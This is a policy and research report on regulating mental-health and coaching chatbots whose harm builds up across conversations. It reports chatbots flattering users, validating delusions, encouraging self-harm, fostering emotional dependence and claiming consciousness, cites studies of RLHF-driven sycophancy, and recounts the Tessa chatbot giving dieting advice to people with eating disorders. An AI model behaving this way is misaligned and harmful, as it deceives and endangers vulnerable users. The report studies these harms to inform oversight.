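# Regulating conversational AI whose clinical harm comes through behaviour rather than advice

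## Coaching chatbots and the authorities that oversee them

Many people now talk to chatbots about worry, loneliness and sleepless nights, and some of them come to harm. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. The familiar kind of harm comes through advice, when one bad message, such as a false dose, leads to an injury. Harm through behaviour comes from how a chatbot acts across many messages. It may agree too readily, soothe the same fear every evening or draw the user into relying on it, and someone checking each reply separately might find nothing wrong.

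Whether an authority can act on harm from a chatbot's behaviour depends a good deal on what sort of product the chatbot is. Medical device law lets a regulator demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but it covers only products whose sellers intend them for medical purposes. Consumer protection law, the law on defective products and a set of newer chatbot statutes don't require a medical purpose, though each has its own tests.

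### Four kinds of product

Because the law looks first to the seller, it helps to sort these products by how companies offer them.

An authorised digital treatment is an app that a device regulator has reviewed as a treatment for a named illness. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Rejoyn as a prescription app to treat symptoms of major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who already take an antidepressant and remain under a clinician's care.

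A coaching tool is a chatbot that a company offers for wellbeing, stress, sleep, habits or emotional support rather than to treat an illness. Ash, from Slingshot AI, is a current example. The psychologist Thomas Hull presented it in November 2025 to the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the FDA. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Hull said Ash supports users with stress and relationship problems, and the company repeatedly tells them that the app cannot diagnose and that they must pair it with professional care.

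Companion chatbots are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) distinguish companions such as Replika from character platforms such as Character.AI. The user of a companion shapes one central chatbot over time, while users of a character platform build chatbots and publish them for others. The term "companion chatbot" can cover both.

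General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude help with everyday tasks at work and at home. Their makers neither design nor sell them as therapists.

Users pay little attention to these boundaries. Scholich and colleagues cite research in which people used companion chatbots as therapists. At the FDA meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a gray area of products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental health tools.

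### How many people use them

Stade and colleagues found that 24% of the US adults they surveyed had used a language model for mental health support. Scholich and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same survey, describe its sample as nationally representative, with more than 1,800 people. Two other surveys found higher rates. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 35% of US respondents used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week, and in Rousmaniere and colleagues' survey, nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had turned to a chatbot for psychological support. It is odd that Ueda's figure for weekly use is higher than Stade's for any use, but one survey asked about AI tools and the other about language models, and they probably reached different people at different times. Together, the surveys support little more than a rough estimate of a quarter to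 a half, depending on the group surveyed.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports all three results, along with the researchers' own survey, conducted in Belgium between October 2025 and March 2026. Of 181 first-year applied psychology students, 73 (40%) had used a chatbot for their mental health. The researchers also surveyed 276 members of the public, recruited because they already used chatbots in this way. This second group can therefore show what users do, but not how common they are.

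Among the student users, 96% had talked to ChatGPT, as had 87% of the public sample. Only 2.5% of the public sample had talked to Replika, and under 1% to Character.AI. Most students (63%) said they used a chatbot because it was always available, and nearly half found it easier to talk to than a real person. More than half of the student users (42) were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

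Most of the students used chatbots this way only rarely. About one in ten did so weekly, and none daily. This helps explain why the surveys differ from the companies' own records, which count conversations instead of people. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, from May 2024 to July 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. In a similar analysis of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, personal guidance, a broader category that includes health questions, made up roughly 6%. Such averages also obscure the people who return every night, in whom harm through behaviour is most likely to build up.

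### What changes when a product is a medical device

Software can be a medical device under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The term covers an article that its seller intends for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body by non-chemical means. Whether software qualifies depends on the seller's objective purpose, which the law calls the intended use. Congress has excluded software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle, as long as that purpose is unrelated to disease.

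In *FDA Perspective* (2025), Gioia Guerrieri, a psychiatrist at the FDA's digital health centre, gave the advisers three examples. An app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress is not a device. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over an app that gives people with diagnosed anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to use when their anxiety rises. This means the agency has chosen not to enforce rules that may legally apply. An app that delivers computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside a clinician's care gets the agency's full oversight.

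Full oversight begins with premarket review. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and sets stricter requirements as the risk rises. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can generally skip the review, while the maker of a high-risk device must apply for premarket approval and show independently that the product is safe and effective. Most AI-enabled devices fall in the middle class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their makers usually file a 510(k), a notification that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new classification through the De Novo process.

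For a mental health product, the evidence usually means a randomised trial against a sham app, because people in such studies tend to improve whatever they receive. One example is Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia (low motivation, loss of pleasure, social withdrawal). *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that patients who used it improved by 6.8 points on a symptom scale after 16 weeks, while those who used the control app improved by 4.2. Without the control group, the maker could have credited the app with all 6.8 points, more than twice its real effect of 2.6.

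The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists the main post-market duties, which apply to all devices on sale unless a regulation exempts them. The maker must register with the agency, list the device, run a quality system, and report corrections and removals. It must also file an adverse event report when the device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury. Patients and clinicians may report such events voluntarily. When the maker wants to change the device, the FDA generally expects a new submission, unless it has already accepted a plan that describes the change and how the maker will test it. This last requirement could be the most burdensome for chatbot makers, because they may replace the underlying model several times a year.

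The FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the definition of a device, so it cannot require the maker of a chatbot outside that definition to run a trial, maintain a quality system or report adverse events. Such a company could learn from its own records that thousands of users were growing more anxious and would not have to tell the agency.

### Who can act, and against what

In the United States, the FDA can act against a company that sells a medical device without the required authorisation or neglects the duties that come with authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not the product is a medical device. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state consumer protection laws and, in some states, new chatbot statutes.

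The European Union has no single counterpart to the FDA. Independent organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, and national authorities can restrict or withdraw products that break the EU's device rules. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can take similar action against devices that fail to meet British rules. Regulators in both systems consider a product's intended purpose, which they determine mainly from the manufacturer's statements.

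When somebody sues, a court can order a company to compensate an injured user or a bereaved family if its product was defective or its conduct careless. The chatbot does not first have to be classified as a medical device.

### What the FDA has authorised so far

In November 2025 the FDA told its advisers that it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health uses. It said it had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that do not use AI. These are for conditions such as insomnia, depression, anxiety, substance use disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and most need a prescription.

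The claim that none uses AI is a little too strong. The agency's own paper includes aids for diagnosing autism among its digital mental health devices, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, an app vendor's page, points to six such AI products on the FDA's public list. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said more carefully at the same meeting that no authorised device used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, for a mental health condition. The advisers therefore had to discuss an invented product, a prescription chatbot for major depression. The chair also told them that broadly available generative tools were not the focus, so the chatbots most people use were largely off the agenda.

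By June 2026 the list had grown to about 1,450 AI devices, and the Congressional Research Service found no generative device among them for any medical use. In March the FDA had granted a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing generative application from the company RecovryAI, but that status speeds up review without replacing it. The agency updated the list again on September 4, and in late October Moen still found no chatbot authorised to diagnose a mental disorder. The newest digital treatment for a psychiatric condition is Motivista, a prescription app for use alongside a clinician's care. Its maker announced the clearance in October.

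AI therapy has nevertheless reached American patients with the FDA's consent, through a pilot programme called TEMPO. Participants must offer a product that meets the definition of a device, for use in clinician-supervised outpatient care. In return, the FDA does not intend to enforce its premarket authorisation requirement while they collect and report data from real use, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). The agency announced the first participant, the diabetes technology firm Dexcom, in July 2026 and later admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, as MedTech Dive reported.

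SonderMind plans an app to supplement therapy or medication for anxiety and depression. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides therapy itself, using an AI voice agent that phones people with depression or anxiety and conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. These patients are on Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly serves older Americans. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that, as a safeguard, a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the content of the sessions, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. The FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot work for the uses being tested.

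Limbic had already taken the ordinary route of device certification in Britain. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company had the first mental health AI product certified there as a class IIa device, a lower-to-middle risk category. Its British products include a chatbot that offers conversational support on demand.

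## What it means to be harmed by a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot's behaviour can harm someone without the wrong or dangerous statement that harm through advice requires a person to act on. Behavioural harm results from a pattern, including facts that no single message reveals, such as how many times the chatbot has already answered the same question.

A rough test for whether an injury came through advice or behaviour is to imagine the conversation with its worst message replaced by a sound one and the rest unchanged. The injury came through advice if this change would probably have prevented it, and through behaviour if it would probably have happened anyway.

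### Tessa, a case of bad advice

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA disabled Tessa on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in screenshots of the conversation.

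This is ordinary diet advice, and Maxwell said it "might sound benign to the general listener", but it was dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to help. A clinician who knew who those people were would have rejected the reply immediately. NEDA said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that Tessa might have given "information that was harmful". Maxwell was testing the chatbot, so the episode is an example of dangerous advice, not of a documented injury.

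The researchers who built Tessa gave it only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that operated it, later added a feature that could generate new ones. NEDA said it never knew of the change, and Cass's founder said the contract covered it. But Cass blamed the scripted text for an earlier complaint, in October 2022, that Tessa had steered a user from "unhealthy" to "healthy" snacks. The wording disappeared soon afterwards. Harm through advice can often be stopped this way, because once somebody finds the bad sentence, the operator can delete it or switch off the feature that produced it.

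### The sleep coach

Suppose a company sells a sleep and stress coach, a chatbot for people who sleep badly, and doesn't offer it as a treatment for any illness. One night an adult user feels her heart fluttering in bed and asks the coach whether palpitations are harmless. It answers that they are common under stress and usually harmless, that it understands why they frighten her, and that she should see a doctor if they continue or if she feels faint or has chest pain. She relaxes and falls asleep.

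She asks again the next night, and the night after that. Eight weeks later she is asking forty times a day and has stopped seeing her friends. Every reply has been accurate and kind and has suggested a doctor, so no single reply stands out as the one to correct.

### Tone: how training on approval produces agreement

Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training. Once a model has learned to produce fluent text, developers commonly ask people to compare its replies and choose the better one. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

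Raters, like people generally, favour information that supports what they already believe, and they enjoy being validated. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a proxy failure: developers want to serve the user's long-term wellbeing, but they train the model on thumbs-up ratings, and the responses that earn them don't always serve that wellbeing.

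Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. In an idealised version of the method, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(β × its reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. With gentle training, it is enough that they score higher on average than correcting replies. Suppose that a model agrees half the time and that agreement earns just 0.2 more reward. With β at 1, it will agree 55% of the time. With β at 10, the figure is 88%. A slight bias in the ratings can thus become a strong habit, though there is much less to amplify if the original model almost always corrects the user.

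Human ratings favour agreeable replies less than is usually assumed, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They graded replies from three collections of human preferences, then took how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly negative in another. The bias therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks for ratings, and how.

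The Meta researchers found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. In one experiment, they trained a small model using grades from another AI system, which they had told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than under rubrics that played those qualities down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that such training can increase agreement but not how often it does. The second source, which arises after training, had a larger effect. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This matters for coaching tools, which may well keep such profiles to personalise their replies.

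The sleep coach is not sycophantic in the strict sense, because it rightly contradicts the user's fear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a failure only when the situation calls for correction, and each of the coach's replies would pass that standard. Training on approval contributes the coach's readiness to soothe whenever someone asks. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models messages about everyday distress. Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated the user's feelings, but only 35% invited the user to explore them. That is a decent way to answer one sad message, but nobody designed it for a user who sends a thousand of them.

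### Reassurance: how relief keeps the fear alive

Reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking to be told that a fear is unfounded. It is prominent in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts drive repetitive rituals, and in health anxiety, in which people misread ordinary bodily sensations as signs of serious illness. Clinicians regard it as closely related to compulsive checking. Asking "is my heart all right?" serves much the same purpose as going back to see whether the stove is off.

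In the sleep coach's case, the cycle would start when the user feels a flutter and takes it for heart disease. Her anxiety climbs, she asks the coach, and within seconds the anxiety drops. That relief makes her more likely to ask next time. Her fear also persists, because getting an answer keeps her from learning that the flutter would have passed anyway and that she could have tolerated not knowing.

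Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten patients with OCD and ten with health anxiety for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017). All those with OCD said reassurance made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. In both groups the benefit was typically short-lived. One woman described leaving the doctor's consulting room and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked.

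Doctors' reassurance can also relieve anxiety only briefly. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) followed 95 outpatients whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. Nearly every recorded consultation included some reassurance. The patients' anxiety fell straight afterwards but was back to its earlier level by the next appointment. When doctors reassured patients by offering a plan, such as an examination or tests, anxiety tended to rise over the following week. The study was observational, and the doctors may have offered plans to the patients with more worrying symptoms. Even so, it casts some doubt on the idea that a chatbot can safely add "see a doctor" to every reply.

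Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, start from exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. Patients face what they fear without performing the ritual, so that they can learn that the feared disaster does not happen. This requires discomfort, delay and uncertainty, which the researchers call therapeutic friction. Other people supply some of it without meaning to, because relatives tire, friends push back and clinicians set limits. A chatbot answers at once, as often as the user likes, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer fits their exact doubt. A person who responded this way would do the same damage, they add, but few people could keep it up.

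This account rests on an analogy between chatbots and over-obliging relatives. The mechanism is well supported for reassurance from people and plausible for reassurance from chatbots, but Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. Cyberchondria, the spiral of anxious searching for health information online, is a precedent, but *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* likewise finds no direct evidence so far that chatbots cause it.

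Simply refusing to answer isn't the remedy either, because all twenty patients interviewed became more fearful when they could not get reassurance, and most kept asking or went to someone else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis think it may help more to move patients from reassurance towards support, meaning help in coping with the distress rather than a judgement about the danger. For the sleep coach, that would mean noticing the repetition and talking about the user's worry instead of her heart. Seven of the ten patients with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking this kind of support for their anxiety.

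### Dependence: memory, availability and engagement

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support. It can begin without anything going wrong. The chatbot is available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, so it becomes the easiest source of comfort. If it stores earlier conversations, the user doesn't have to explain herself as she would to a friend she hasn't seen for a month. Evenings with the chatbot also take time away from friends, and as those friendships weaken, she has fewer people to turn to instead.

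*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on companion chatbots, linked long-term memory, constant availability, personalisation, voice calls, game-like rewards and alerts to users' accounts of constant use. These are associations, and lonelier people may be more likely to choose such products. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, adds that once someone is attached to a chatbot, the company's subscription terms, memory limits and model changes affect the relationship, making an emotional dependence economic and technical as well.

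Some companion chatbots go further and act as if they need the user. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that called the relationship irreplaceable or made their love conditional on the user's investment. One constantly asked a woman for reassurance that she loved it, reversing the roles in the sleep coach example. Another told a participant whose parents didn't support her going to a concert that her parents might not understand how much it meant to her. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that businesses that earn money from engagement have a reason to build such features.

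The sleep coach does none of this; it is simply available and answers. The same paper lists consistent availability, validation and empathic replies among the features designers can keep, because they support secure attachment. That may be right for a lonely user, but for someone with health anxiety, getting an answer at any hour is a large part of the problem. It is hard to see how one fixed design could suit both.

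### When belief and agreement feed each other

*Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. For example, a user might say he suspects his coworkers are plotting against him. The chatbot tends to agree with users, so it replies, fluently and confidently, that his suspicion is reasonable. He takes this as the view of a knowledgeable outsider, although it repeats his own interpretation. He grows surer and writes back in stronger terms. The model's next reply is based partly on those words, so it leans further his way.

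To test the idea, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot, in one of six styles from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other. Because no people took part, the simulations show how the model adapts to a suspicious user but little about how people would respond. They call many aspects of the proposal speculative.

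The loop also works on less dramatic beliefs. By answering the user's question seriously every time, the sleep coach goes along with her belief that a heart flutter calls for an answer, even though the two never agree that her heart is diseased.

### Why checking single messages finds nothing

A careful reviewer who pulled one of the coach's replies from the log would pass it. The medical statement is correct, the tone is kind, the reply includes a referral to a doctor with sensible warning signs, and the user has said nothing about harming herself. But the question and reply from the first night may be identical, word for word, to the last ones of week eight. A reviewer who sees only a single exchange must then pass both or fail both, and failing both would mean forbidding a good answer to a reasonable question.

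Researchers have begun to test longer conversations, though much of that work deals with a different weakness. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 conversations chosen because the first violation came after the opening. A test of opening replies would miss those violations, but a reviewer who read every reply separately could still catch them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) comes closer. It treats one flagged reply as too little evidence of psychological harm and looks for flags that recur or cluster across a conversation. However, such a system would find nothing to flag in the coach's replies.

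In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) examine replies that seem helpful in isolation but do harm as they accumulate. They conclude that the unit of safety should be the conversation, not the single output. In their simulations, risk generally rose as conversations went on, but it was lowest for users who had OCD or wanted reassurance. Perhaps the chatbots handle those users well. It is also possible that the conversations were too short to show a harm that takes weeks to develop, since they were capped at ten turns, which the sleep coach's user gets through in about four hours.

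### Hard cases

Suppose a man believes his neighbours are poisoning his food. If a chatbot tells him that they are, it has made a false statement, and if he attacks a neighbour because of it, the harm came through advice. The chatbot may instead tell him that this must be terrifying and that his caution makes sense. That reply makes almost no factual claim that could be refuted, but it endorses his stance. Shapira and colleagues define stance broadly enough to include beliefs that a user only implies or reveals over several turns. A reviewer who knew what he believed might well object to that reply by itself. Yet if his conviction grew stronger over a month of such replies, correcting one of them would have changed little, and the harm came mainly through behaviour. Real cases will often involve harm through both advice and behaviour.

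A missed crisis is harder to classify. A user writes that she intends to kill herself tonight, and the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise. The exercise is harmless and nothing in the reply is false, so acting on it does not injure her. The failure is an omission in a single reply, not a pattern, so neither definition fits it well. In practice it resembles bad advice, since anyone who read the exchange would see the failure and a better reply might have prevented the injury. A missed crisis becomes a matter of behaviour when the crisis is not clear from any single message, for instance when a user sleeps a little less each week, begins giving things away and speaks more and more of being a burden.

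After months of warm conversation, a chatbot might tell a user that he can safely stop his antidepressant overnight. If he does so and is harmed, the harm comes through advice, because it would not have happened without that statement. The chatbot's warmth may still have made him more likely to follow the advice, though Dohnány and colleagues found only limited evidence for this effect. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more with how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than with how conscious it seemed. They also cite work in which training a chatbot to be more empathetic made it more prone to errors and to validating mistaken beliefs. A warm manner could therefore contribute to the bad advice itself, as well as to the user's willingness to follow it.

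### Does all conduct reduce to content?

A sceptic might say that there is no real distinction between harm through behaviour and harm through advice. A chatbot only produces text, so it can affect people only through the content of its messages. On this view, if the sleep coach's user was harmed, some reply must have been wrong. For example, the fortieth reply of the day should have pointed out that she had already asked 39 times.

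Single replies do steer conversations. In simulated conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, though only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. Any repair of the sleep coach would also have to work through better messages at the right moments.

A chatbot's fortieth reply can be wrong only because of the 39 before it, when the same words would be right for a first-time user. If "content" means what a message says, then two messages with the same content can differ in whether they do harm, so harmful behaviour can't be reduced to harmful content. The reduction works if "content" means the whole transcript, but only because the word then covers the timing and repetition that "behaviour" was meant to pick out. Even this definition leaves out alerts, the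 speed of the answers and the service's constant availability.

It is also hard to say which reply was the wrong one. Answering her was surely fine the third time she asked and surely wasn't by the fortieth time in a day, but no single reply in between made the coach harmful. A developer could still set a limit, perhaps by having the chatbot change its approach after the fifth similar question in an evening. That rule would be sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and the software would have to count similar questions to follow it.

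## What the evidence shows about behavioural harm

The sleep coach's user is fictional, and nobody knows how many real people resemble her. Researchers have mostly studied related problems, such as loneliness, delusional beliefs and the effects of chatbots agreeing too much with users. Many of the most serious accounts come from people who already blame a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of cause. Experiments can establish cause, but most have lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks and found fairly mild effects in the general public.

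### Reports of delusions and other harms

The Human Line Project, a support group for people with experience of chatbot harm, collects accounts through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the accounts gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and submissions with too little detail, they had 185 accounts, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience recorded which features each account mentioned, such as lost sleep or hospital stays, and a third rater settled disagreements.

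The raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). Grandiose beliefs were the most common kind, and in 47 of the 102 the person believed that the AI was conscious. Across all the reports, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59, challenged them in only three, and encouraged harm in 21. Of the 95 first-hand accounts, 28 described a chatbot that claimed to be conscious and 20 described one that claimed a special connection with the user. The consequences included hospitalisation for 39 people, job loss for 31, and suicide in four of the second-hand reports.

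These counts cannot give a rate of harm, because the form attracted people who wanted to report harm and there is no matching count of unharmed users. The form also asked relatives and friends directly whether the person had become isolated, and 84% of their reports mention isolation, compared with 31% of first-hand reports. The question may explain some of that gap, but relatives may also notice withdrawal that the person does not, or report mainly the worst cases.

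The cause is just as uncertain, because the accounts are retrospective and the researchers could not verify any diagnosis. Someone entering a manic episode often sleeps little and writes a lot, so a month of all-night chats may be an early symptom as well as a cause. Even whether someone had delusions was hard to judge from such short descriptions, and the paired raters initially agreed on only 71% of the accounts.

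The timing is weak evidence that changes to ChatGPT may have contributed. Where reports gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across chats. But only 86 reports gave a date, chatbot use was growing anyway, and the form opened in August, when people would have remembered those months most easily. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, meaning a first indication that something deserves proper investigation.

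Posts on Reddit are even weaker evidence. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to sort posts from two forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The main theme was addiction, dependency or displaced relationships in 176 posts, and relapse, recovery or support in another 153. Addiction is expected to be a common theme in a forum about it. Still, the posts about relapse suggest that some people try to stop and cannot, which a survey of contented users would miss.

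### How many users might be affected

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Signs of this attachment appeared in about 0.03% of messages. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

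ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, worked out that 0.15% of them came to 1.2 million people. In September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the rate were unchanged, the number would now be

1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000.

The 1.8 million figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The rate is more than a year old, and OpenAI's models and number of users have changed since then.

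The original rate may also be inaccurate, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is over-attached, and that a detector finds 80% of these users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 999. The resulting estimate of 0.18% would be nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged users would not be over-attached. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. The estimate could also be too low, since a user who depends on ChatGPT every evening may never write anything that reveals it.

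OpenAI also reported that, after an update to its GPT-5 model, replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in actual use. The company set those standards with advice from clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies they judged across its mental health categories. The change in replies is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report whether users became less dependent.

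### What agreement does to people

The clearest causal evidence concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

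They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either affirmed or questioned their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the other group, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants who read affirming replies rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

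Participants were randomly assigned to models, so the models' agreement very probably caused these differences. Neither a warmer, more human style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI changed the differences significantly, which suggests that labelling alone would not solve the problem. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, which gives companies a reason not to make them less sycophantic.

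These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after a single session. They cannot show whether anyone actually apologised less, or whether the effect would grow or fade over a month of such chats. The "dependence" in the title is mainly a wish to use the model again, which is much weaker than being unable to cut down.

### Time spent, loneliness and dependence

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people,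 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, reports that the team registered its main questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

The randomised comparisons found small, mixed effects. For the same time spent, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Among heavy users, time spent was more strongly linked to dependence in those assigned non-personal topics. It would therefore be rash to assume that a general assistant is safe because people mostly ask it practical questions, or that a more human-sounding product is always worse.

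The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, with more problematic use. But participants chose how long to spend, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer. Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start helps, but it cannot account for changes during the study, such as a friend moving away. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out the season or the holidays as the explanation.

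*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who talked to chatbots most intensively at the first survey tended to still be doing so at the second, and by then they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, but heavy use at the first survey did not by itself predict lower wellbeing at the second.

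The researchers think that chatbots displace human company, and their figures suggest how large this effect might be. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of chatbot use scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on time spent with others in person. One standard deviation more in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying 0.17 by 0.15 gives a loss of wellbeing through this route of roughly 0.03 standard deviations (the researchers, using unrounded figures, report 0.02). An average user would barely notice a loss this small, though a few people could still have lost a great deal.

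Causation could also run in the opposite direction. The second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same time, so people who were losing friends may have turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have included both those who lost interest and those who fared worst. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

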